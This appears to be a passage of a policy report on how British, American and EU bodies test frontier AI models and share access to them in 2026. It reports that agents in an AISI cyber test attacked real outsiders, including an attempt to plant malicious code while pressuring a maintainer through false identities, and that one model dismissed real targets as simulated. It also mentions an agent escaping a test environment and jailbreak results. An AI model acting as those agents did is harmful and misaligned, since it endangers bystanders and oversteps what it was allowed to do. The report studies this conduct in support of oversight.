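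A later test suggests that this had not happened by July. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, on 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. If those models included the April ones, the gap was more than three months, which is compatible with AISI's earlier estimate. Kimi K3's safeguards did nothing to stop it from helping with attacks.

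Even if open-weight models trail the leading models by several months, defenders have little time. AISI has found that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete on their own doubles every few months, and that the pace has increased. A company that needs a year to replace an old computer system has to start before open-weight models catch up.

### The July 2026 incident

In late July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's cyber tests took harmful action against real people and organisations. AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers to measure the models' full capabilities. Both choices were common in such tests.

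AISI reported that agents acted outside the test 19 times across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person in charge, who refused to accept the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

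On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and ended all the runs within about an hour. The behaviour had begun on 25 July, so the agents had been able to act for up to three days. AISI had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. It had also continued to treat open internet access as an acceptable risk while the models became more capable.

Some of the instructions contained mistakes that made the task look impossible to complete within the rules, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. These faults only partly explain what happened, because some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI had given the agents the internet connection they used, so they did not have to break out of an isolated system. Because the set-up was unusual, the figure of 10 runs in 122 cannot be used to estimate how often the same models would misbehave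 in ordinary use.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and published an account of the incident in August. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most testing around 1 October, about nine weeks after the discovery. By then it had tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, with help from the NCSC. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. AISI also planned an independent review by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models.

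Real attackers have the internet, so tests that restrict it under the new rules may underestimate what attackers could do with a model. AISI hopes to keep most of the realism by allowing only the connections a task needs. The small loss of accuracy seems justified, since a government that harms bystanders while testing for danger would quickly lose the trust its access depends on.

AISI researchers later recreated the situation in a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Models often suspect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may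 not carry over to real use, and bad behaviour may partly reflect a belief that nobody will get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise testers to treat such bad behaviour as important evidence. The July incident supports this advice, because the people Mythos 5 dismissed as simulated were real.

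## When Washington held American models back from British testers

In September 2026, AISI did not receive a new American model despite its voluntary agreements. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. These reports were 17 days apart, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri treat that interval as the length of AISI's loss of access. But Anthropic had released a model on 1 September without giving it to AISI, 40 days before the reported reversal.

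### From an export ban to a request

The Trump administration had been worried about the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos models since the spring. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, had held two meetings with technology companies and trade groups about the risks.

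In June the Commerce Department went much further and imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and its more restricted version, Fable 5. The order barred foreign users, and Anthropic withdrew both models (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). The department later lifted the controls. Also in June, the White House asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

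British ministers still seemed confident in August. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Reuters journalist Sandle that AISI had early access to almost every Western frontier model, and that only the United States had anything similar. He would consider regulation if voluntary testing no longer protected the public. The next day, American officials met developers to finalise a pre-release security review of closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026).

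On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 went on general sale, while Mythos 5.1 went only to selected American organisations. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had bypassed the institute (AISI) for the first time. OpenAI was still cooperating, and AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in the week of its release on 3 September.

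It is less clear what happened to the next models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treats them as the models the White House had asked the companies to hold back. Neither company had confirmed this when the article appeared.

### Who confirmed what?

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
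| Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations at launch | Anthropic's announcement |
| AISI did not have access to it | AISI's director, Henry de Zoete |
| The White House asked for new models to go to American testers first | Two unnamed people who spoke to Politico, one of them a senior US official, and a British official who spoke to Bloomberg |
| The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director | Politico's report |
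| The White House reversed its decision | The Telegraph's report |
| AISI is testing models before release again | AISI's own publications in December |

Officials from both governments described the request, so its existence is fairly well established, but its date and exact terms are not. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing models and that Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 as a result. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) instead calls it a request. The request could have caused the restriction only if officials made it before 1 September.

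The senior US official's remark to Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" suggests that they did (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). If so, AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra is harder to explain, unless American testers had already finished testing that model or OpenAI had not yet agreed to wait.

Neither company explained its response. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the request so far. Anthropic's launch announcement had said that it was working with the US government to extend access to more "domestic and international partners as quickly as possible".

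The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the original request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, cites only the Telegraph for the reversal, and representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment. The Telegraph also listed Google DeepMind among the companies that could share models again, although the September reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

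AISI's later work is better evidence that early access has resumed. On 1 December it published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a study of OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI must have cooperated, but the tests could have taken place after release. The next day it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which drew on what AISI called "our pre-deployment testing". This included tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. AISI therefore has early access to at least some Anthropic models again, though American officials may still see them first.

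### The American case for going first

The senior official told Politico that the policy was in place because the developers are American companies and the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

The security argument for holding models back is strong. A model that can find flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders, so early access gives either side an advantage. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. If American officials used such a model to find a serious flaw in the software that runs power stations, they would need time to repair it. Until then, every additional group with access would increase the risk of a leak. American repairs to widely used software would also protect Britain.

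AISI also wants models with their safeguards off, when they are most dangerous. Mythos 5 had carried out most of the attacks on outsiders during AISI's July incident. No official has publicly linked that incident to the request, but it would have been a reasonable cause for caution. In June, Washington had also limited which American companies could use GPT-5.6, so its restrictions did not apply only to foreigners. If several leading developers were based in London, the British government might well insist on seeing their models before sharing them with Washington.

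These arguments justify an American head start more easily than leaving AISI out until after release. Britain has to defend its own hospitals and banks against the same models, and it cannot recover lost preparation time. A second team of testers may also find weaknesses that the first team missed. AISI's specialists got hacking tips out of a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and they share such findings with the developer.

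The security argument is also weaker for Mythos 5.1 than it seems, because anyone who defeated Fable 5.1's safeguards could have used the same underlying model. Anthropic had not, however, found a critical way to defeat them. An American head start of a week or two, followed by British tests before release, would have met most of Washington's concern. The main drawback would have been a later launch for the developer, unless both governments tested at the same time.

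### No law to invoke and nothing to compute

Britain had no legal remedy because AISI's agreements were voluntary and neither company had broken a British law. Britain also has no dedicated AI regulator. It relies on existing authorities for areas such as competition and health and safety, and none of them has a general power to demand an unreleased model. British courts could not have ordered the White House to withdraw its request.

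Even if Britain's AIRR had been twenty times as large, AISI would still have been waiting for Anthropic's permission, because the parameters of Mythos 5.1 were on machines that the company controlled.

### What AISI could still examine

AISI, like any customer, could test Fable 5.1 from the day of its release. It could attack the safeguards and measure what the public could get from the model, but not the model's full hacking ability, because Anthropic reserved the more permissive safeguards for approved users (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). Anyone could use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, but its filters blocked many other cyber tasks, including some harmless ones. Testing after release also gives defenders no warning, since criminals can start using the model on the same day.

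AISI could also keep testing open-weight models. If these still trailed closed models by the 4 to 7 months AISI had measured on cyber tasks, an open-weight model from late September would have matched closed models from roughly late February to late May. AISI could have learned from testing it what many attackers would soon be able to do, but not what Mythos 5.1 could already do.

Published reports were the quickest source of information about Mythos 5.1 itself. Anthropic's system card covered cyber, biological and other risks. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Officials in London could read this on the day of release, but they would have been relying on a company's assessment of its own product.

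Outside reports offered only a partial check. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days before release and assessed its ability to do AI research, but not its ability to hack. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The report gave AISI a useful second opinion on one risk, but it could not replace a British test with the safeguards off.

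AISI could not have made full use of early access throughout the dispute anyway. It had paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident and did not resume most testing until around 1 October, a week into the 17 days.

### Would a legal duty have helped?

Parliament could require developers to give AISI access before they sell a model in Britain. Such a law would have given OpenAI and Anthropic a legal reason to refuse the White House's request, and British officials could have enforced the law if the companies had agreed to the request. The companies might then have had to either let AISI test Opus 5.5 and the new GPT-6 models or delay launching them in Britain.

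It would probably have done less for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was not offering that version to British customers, so a duty that applied only to products on the British market would not have covered it. A broader duty could cover any model from a company that does business in Britain, but it would be hard to enforce. A fine or court case would have taken far longer than 17 days. The White House could also have replaced its request with an export control order, as the Commerce Department had done in June. An American company would almost certainly have obeyed that order and paid the British fine or left the British market.

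A legal duty would still have made the dispute more difficult for Washington, which would have had to issue a formal order against an ally instead of making a quiet request. Such a duty would also be more effective against developers with many staff and assets in Britain, most clearly Google DeepMind, which is American-owned but has its headquarters in London.

### Would a treaty or a contract have helped?

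An agreement with the American government would address the source of the problem. It could give American officials a fixed period to review each model and then guarantee AISI access before release. In September 2026, British ministers could have cited the deadline instead of lobbying for an exception. American officials might also have been more willing to share a model under written security rules, such as limits on internet access during tests.

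But no British court could enforce a treaty against the White House, and an administration could ignore a deadline if it accepted some damage to relations with Britain. A non-binding memorandum would be easier to sign but also to ignore. Britain would also have to offer something in return, perhaps a promise to share AISI's results with American officials first.

AISI could instead seek binding contracts with developers. A contract would probably excuse a company from giving access if its own government forbade it, but could still require access if the government had only asked the company to withhold it. So a contract might have made a difference in September, if OpenAI and Anthropic had been willing to sign one. But they would have had little reason to accept an obligation that could put them in conflict with Washington.

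### What could Britain bargain with?

Threatening to restrict access to the British market is a weak tactic for a government trying to attract AI companies. During the 17 days, ministers could have stopped departments from buying Anthropic's or OpenAI's products without passing a law. But that would have punished the companies for a decision made in Washington. It would also have hurt the government, because ministers planned to use frontier AI to defend departments against cyberattacks, Butcher reports.

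AISI's expertise is a more useful asset because the developers benefit from it. They have repaired safeguards after AISI found weaknesses, and they could tell American officials that British tests make their products safer. The Telegraph credited the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan, which makes persuasion the only response with any evidence of success in this dispute. That evidence is thin, because what Narayan offered is not publicly known and the administration was also becoming more willing to regulate AI. On 9 October, two days before the reported reversal, its AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

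Most countries have less to offer than Britain. A government without an experienced testing team would have had little to bargain with, and would not have had early access in the first place.

### Work that needs no early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri would make the dispute matter less by shifting more of AISI's effort away from pre-release tests. They want AISI to help build a British assurance industry of firms that check whether AI systems are safe and reliable. AISI could set requirements for firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service could certify those that met them. They also suggest research into how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. They think AISI could act as an impartial mediator on technical questions because it belongs to neither AI superpower.

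None of this would have brought Mythos 5.1 to London any sooner, but more of AISI's work would have continued during the 17 days. It would be a good way to limit the damage from another interruption, but a poor replacement for early access, because ministers cannot use certified firms or better research methods to find out what an unreleased model can do. Giving up that access would also make it harder for AISI to recruit.

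## The United States: voluntary testing and a classified review

Two American agencies test advanced AI models for the federal government, and developers' participation is officially voluntary. A small centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, runs unclassified tests under agreements with developers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, has the deciding role in a classified review of how well models can hack. President Trump ordered that review in June 2026, three months before the White House asked companies to withhold new models from British testers.

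### Three names in three years

The NIST centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023. A few days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. The institute had no such power. It tested models, wrote guidance and worked with similar bodies abroad. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

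In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's announcement he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI continued to test models, but it concentrated on dangers that testers could demonstrate, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also took on work largely unrelated to safety, including tracking foreign competitors and opposing foreign regulation of American technology. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service sees a similar shift across federal policy, from making AI follow human values to guarding against threats such as cyberattacks.

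On 29 September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order gave the centre its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its mandate seems to have stayed the same, since NIST introduces the centre in almost the same words that the Commerce Department used in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The new term is confusing because, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, whereas NIST now uses "SI" for any commercial model.

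### What CAISSI does

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is the industry's main contact in the federal government for testing and joint research. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security. It also helps write voluntary standards, compares American models with those of adversaries, and checks the adversaries' models for hidden flaws and foreign influence. In late 2026 it was seeking comments on draft guidance for uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people perform a task. It had also published advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing.

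CAISI has been told to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is an unusual instruction for a testing body. A European official who reads a reassuring CAISI report on an American model has to remember that the centre is also supposed to argue against strict European rules for such models. The two jobs are compatible in principle, because a government can argue more convincingly that a rule is unnecessary if it has tested for the danger the rule addresses. But other governments would need to see CAISI publish unfavourable findings about American companies before they could trust its reassuring reports.

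The centre began with a budget of about $10 million, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025), a wiki entry and so a weaker source than an official budget. Britain's AISI now gets roughly eight times as much each year. NIST's description of CAISI gives no budget or headcount. The Congressional Research Service notes that agencies must carry out Trump's June order with existing funds.

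Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the centre in August 2024, promising it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service criticises these early agreements because they did not cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the test results. But the agreements did produce useful findings. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another trick could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

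The centre also tests models jointly with AISI. In their first evaluation together, in 2024, they examined a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. In 2026 they tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. The two bodies can keep testing open-weight models together even when Washington restricts access to closed ones.

### Purchasing as a lever

The federal government can also influence developers as a customer. NIST reports that CAISI signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. Under this agreement, CAISI supports evaluations when the GSA buys models for USAi, a service that lets federal employees use AI from several companies.

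This gives a test result a consequence without a new law. If CAISI finds that an attacker can easily hijack a model, the GSA can ask the developer to fix it or leave the model out of the service. A developer that wants federal customers then has a commercial reason to cooperate. But if the GSA refuses a model, the developer could still sell it to everyone else, and the refusal would matter little to a company with few government sales. Ropes & Gray, an American law firm, argues that purchasing rules can spread beyond their original purpose. It says, for example, that California's certification scheme for companies that sell AI to the state could shape what other buyers expect.

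The government can also stop using a company's products for reasons unrelated to test results. O'Brien reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) that Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war. Anthropic sued, and the case was still in court in June 2026. A company in that position might reasonably doubt that a good CAISI result would win back its federal customers.

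### Tests of Chinese models

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It then evaluated two models from another Chinese company, Z.ai: GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, and GLM-5.3, released on 14 August. All three are open-weight.

In September 2025 the centre published its first large assessment of this kind, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In software engineering and cyber tasks, the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading Chinese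 government narratives four times as often as the American models did.

These comparisons warrant caution. The assessment found that an American model could match DeepSeek's performance for 35 per cent less money, but that figure depended on choosing one small model, GPT-5-mini. The jailbreak result is useful to a company choosing a chatbot, but less useful for judging the danger from criminals, who can retrain any open-weight model, including an American one, to remove its refusals. Lutnick also presented the results as proof of American dominance, and the centre's mandate includes promoting American standards abroad.

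AISI, which has no duty to promote American companies, also found in its own tests of hacking skill that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were months behind the leading closed models. That supports the centre's general finding that Chinese open-weight models trail American closed ones, although it doesn't confirm the measurements of cost or political bias.

### The June 2026 order, clause by clause

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June, and the Federal Register, the government's official journal, published it three days later. Much of the order is about defending computers in government, hospitals, banks and utilities. Section 3 covers new AI models, and officials had until 1 August to work out the details.

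Section 3(a) calls for classified benchmarks that measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials must also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not define. Because the benchmarks cover only hacking, a model that could guide a novice through growing a dangerous pathogen would not be reviewed if it were poor at hacking, though CAISI could still test it under a separate agreement.

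The NSA director decides whether a model is covered, but must first consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cyber defence agency CISA, and other defence officials as appropriate. NIST has a say in the design of the process but is not listed among the bodies to consult on individual models. Ropes & Gray considers it significant that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, makes this decision about commercial products.

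Section 3(b) describes a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, they can give officials access for up to 30 days, with protections for trade secrets and limits on how officials use the model. They can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to get the model early so they can strengthen their defences.

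Under the order, the 30-day period comes before release to the trusted partners, although news reports have often described it as a review before public release. The public may therefore have to wait longer, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model to themselves.

Section 3(c) forbids officials from reading section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore impose export controls on Anthropic's models less than two weeks later without contradicting the order.

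Under Section 5, the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If officials kept a model for 40 days or leaked its details, the developer would need to rely on a contract or another law.

### One model's route through the review

Suppose that on 1 March an American company finishes a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company hopes to put it on general sale at the end of April, and asks the government whether it is a covered frontier model.

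The company has to ask because the threshold is classified. NSA testers run their benchmarks, and on 10 March the director decides that the model is covered. The order sets no deadline for this decision, so waiting for it could take longer than the review itself.

Officials then get access until 9 April at the latest. In the second week they use the model to find a serious flaw in equipment that controls water pumps. A clearinghouse that the order created for software flaws can pass the finding to the manufacturer, which starts work on a repair. Officials would learn much less if the company gave them only the public version, with its safeguards on. The order refers only to "access", so the company and the government would have to agree on which version officials get.

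On 9 April the model goes to the trusted partners. The company and the officials have agreed on the pump manufacturer, several utilities and a large American bank. The company also wants to include a foreign bank, one of its best customers, but officials object. Under the order, the two sides are supposed to collaborate on the list, but there is no rule for resolving disagreements, and the company could legally give the foreign bank access unless another law prevented it.

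By late April the manufacturer has repaired its newest pumps but not the older ones. Officials ask for three more weeks before general release. The order gives them no power to require the delay, so the company could refuse and launch on time. It could also have skipped the process in March without breaking any rule. But its executives would remember that the Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, and they might well agree to wait.

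### A finished framework that remains secret

The Trump administration met its deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary tests were ready, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The administration invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to a meeting the next day. Public concern about hacking had grown in the preceding days. Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into three companies' systems during cyber tests, and OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

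The official did not say which measurements the government would use or how it would report results. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House also refused to say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

More than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House in September asking it to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had shown it to selected technology companies in August but mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. The organisations argued that this favours the largest companies. A small developer that does not know the rules may hire the wrong testers or plan a launch date it cannot meet, while a large competitor can prepare its next model for the review.

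Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that officials had blacked out almost everything of substance, leaving little beyond the names of two senior technology officials involved in the discussions. The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

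In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The trusted partner programme was equally unclear. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described a place in it as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations. The launch is the best clue to how the framework works in practice, and it matches the trusted partner stage of the June order. It does not prove that the NSA director had designated Mythos 5.1 as a covered model, because Anthropic had limited access to earlier Mythos models before the order existed.

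### How voluntary is it?

A White House official told the broadcaster CNBC in July that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". But two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate who could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen their own early users through the programmes Project Glasswing and Daybreak.

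One of CNBC's sources also claimed that Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws, would put the White House in charge of approving which companies got new models. This would go well beyond the June order. Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of repairs, and officials are to work with developers to choose partners. Constantin (2026) repeats the claim in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, but relies on CNBC's reporting and so adds no independent evidence.

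OpenAI's statement is stronger evidence than either anonymous account. When the company limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved customers in June, it said it was acting at the administration's request and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". OpenAI could have refused, but it was probably under some pressure, since it accepted the restriction while publicly objecting to it.

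That pressure could come from export controls, as Anthropic's experience shows. The Commerce Department's controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were legally binding. On 26 June the department let a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable for a few more days. Stanford security expert Alex Stamos told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the block. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable 5 and found no risks beyond those of publicly available models.

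These events are good evidence of what the government can do to a developer that disappoints it, but poor evidence of how the framework treats companies, because they happened before officials finished it. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, suggested in June that the export ban might preview the administration's approach to regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering selling shares to the public, which made an unexpected ban on a flagship product especially costly.

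The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. That is fair for OpenAI and Anthropic, at least for models with strong hacking skills, but "licensing" is less accurate. A licensing system normally applies to everyone in an industry, has written criteria and lets applicants appeal. The American arrangement seems to apply to a few large companies and has no public criteria. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected in June that officials were deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Companies may find the arrangement easier to live with than a licence when relations with the White House are good, and much harder when they are bad.

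Developers have their own reasons to take part. Government testers may find a flaw before criminals do, and a developer that has cooperated is less likely to take all the blame if its model later helps an attacker. Ropes & Gray expects wide participation to make the framework a normal standard of care, so that companies outside it face damage to their reputations. Many voluntary standards create that kind of pressure, but it is unusual that the department that houses CAISSI can also restrict a model's export.

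David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, opposes heavy restrictions for a different reason. Reacting to Kimi K3 in July, he warned that America would lose the AI race if it burdened itself with rules that other countries ignored. Kimi K3 had largely caught up in general ability with the models Washington had just restricted, but the joint British and American test found it far behind in exploiting browser flaws. A delay of a few weeks would probably still have left American companies ahead in the area the NSA reviews.

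### Should the NSA both set the threshold and apply it?

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Iris Liu argues that the June order gives the NSA director too much authority. The director helps set the standard for covered models and then decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is badly designed, no outside expert would be able to tell. A test that is too easy would needlessly delay harmless models, while one that is too hard would let a dangerous model through.

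Many regulators both write standards and apply them. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, publishes guidance on testing medicines and then decides which to approve. But companies can read its criteria, outside scientists can criticise them, and a rejected applicant can appeal. The NSA's double role is more worrying because its criteria are secret. The agency may also have its own interest in the result, since it breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. A model that finds unknown software flaws could help with both jobs, and officials may disagree about whether to repair a flaw or keep it for spying.

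There is still a good case for keeping the tests themselves secret. As with AISI's cyber tests, developers could train models on any questions that became public. A developer might also weaken a model just enough to stay under a published threshold while keeping most of its hacking skill. Realistic tests may contain security flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and publishing them would help criminals. Foreign governments could also learn which American systems the NSA worries about most.

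These arguments do not justify keeping the whole framework secret. Officials could publish the deadline for a decision, the rules for handling a company's data, the procedure for disputes and the qualifications for trusted partners without revealing any test questions. AISI already reports on its cyber tests in a similar way. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer on the case, calls criteria known only to a few powerful people "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". Favouritism is a realistic concern in the choice of trusted partners, because a bank or security company that gets a powerful model weeks early has an advantage over its competitors.

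Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether the review works. The Congressional Research Service says the review could fail if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the danger. It also warns that a government collection of sensitive information about models would be an attractive target for hackers. Members of Congress could examine these risks in classified briefings, but most independent experts could not.

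Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and staff who can work with classified material, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government officials would still make the final decision. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

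Publishing the partner criteria would be easy and would not expose the tests. Deciding whether to use the outside assessors is harder. They would be independent of the developers but much less independent of the NSA, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds several of the centres. They could still catch technical mistakes if the NSA let them see the benchmarks and record their disagreements. Liu accepts that another layer of assessment would take time. But if the assessors reviewed the benchmarks in advance instead of rechecking every model, they would use little or none of the 30 days.

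## The European AI Office: testing backed by fines

The European Commission's AI Office can require a company to hand over an AI model for testing, which neither AISI nor the American centre CAISI can do. If the tests go badly, the Commission can order the company to make the model safer or take it off the European market. A company that refuses to cooperate risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. These powers come from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, and they took effect on 2 August 2026. By early December the Office had used only the mildest of them, the power to ask questions that a company must answer.

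Formally, the powers belong to the Commission, the EU's executive. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that uses them.

### Which models the Act covers

The Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The rules apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. As a rule of thumb, Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can produce text, speech, images or video. The largest model in AISI's study of corrupted documents took 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is below that threshold.

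Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI that escapes human control. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Grok 4's training took 50 times that amount. The EU's own supercomputer, JUPITER, could pass the threshold in about 12 days if nobody else were using it.

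Training compute is a convenient measure because a developer can calculate it before a run starts, when there is no model to test. But it is a rough guide to danger. DeepSeek's highly capable V3 model used less than half the threshold in its final training run. The Act therefore allows a developer above the threshold to argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and allows the Commission to classify a model below it as a systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold as the technology develops.

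| Duty | Other general-purpose models | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for the AI Office | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or learning that the model will | No | Yes |
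| Test the model, including by attacking its safeguards | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware against attack | No | Yes |

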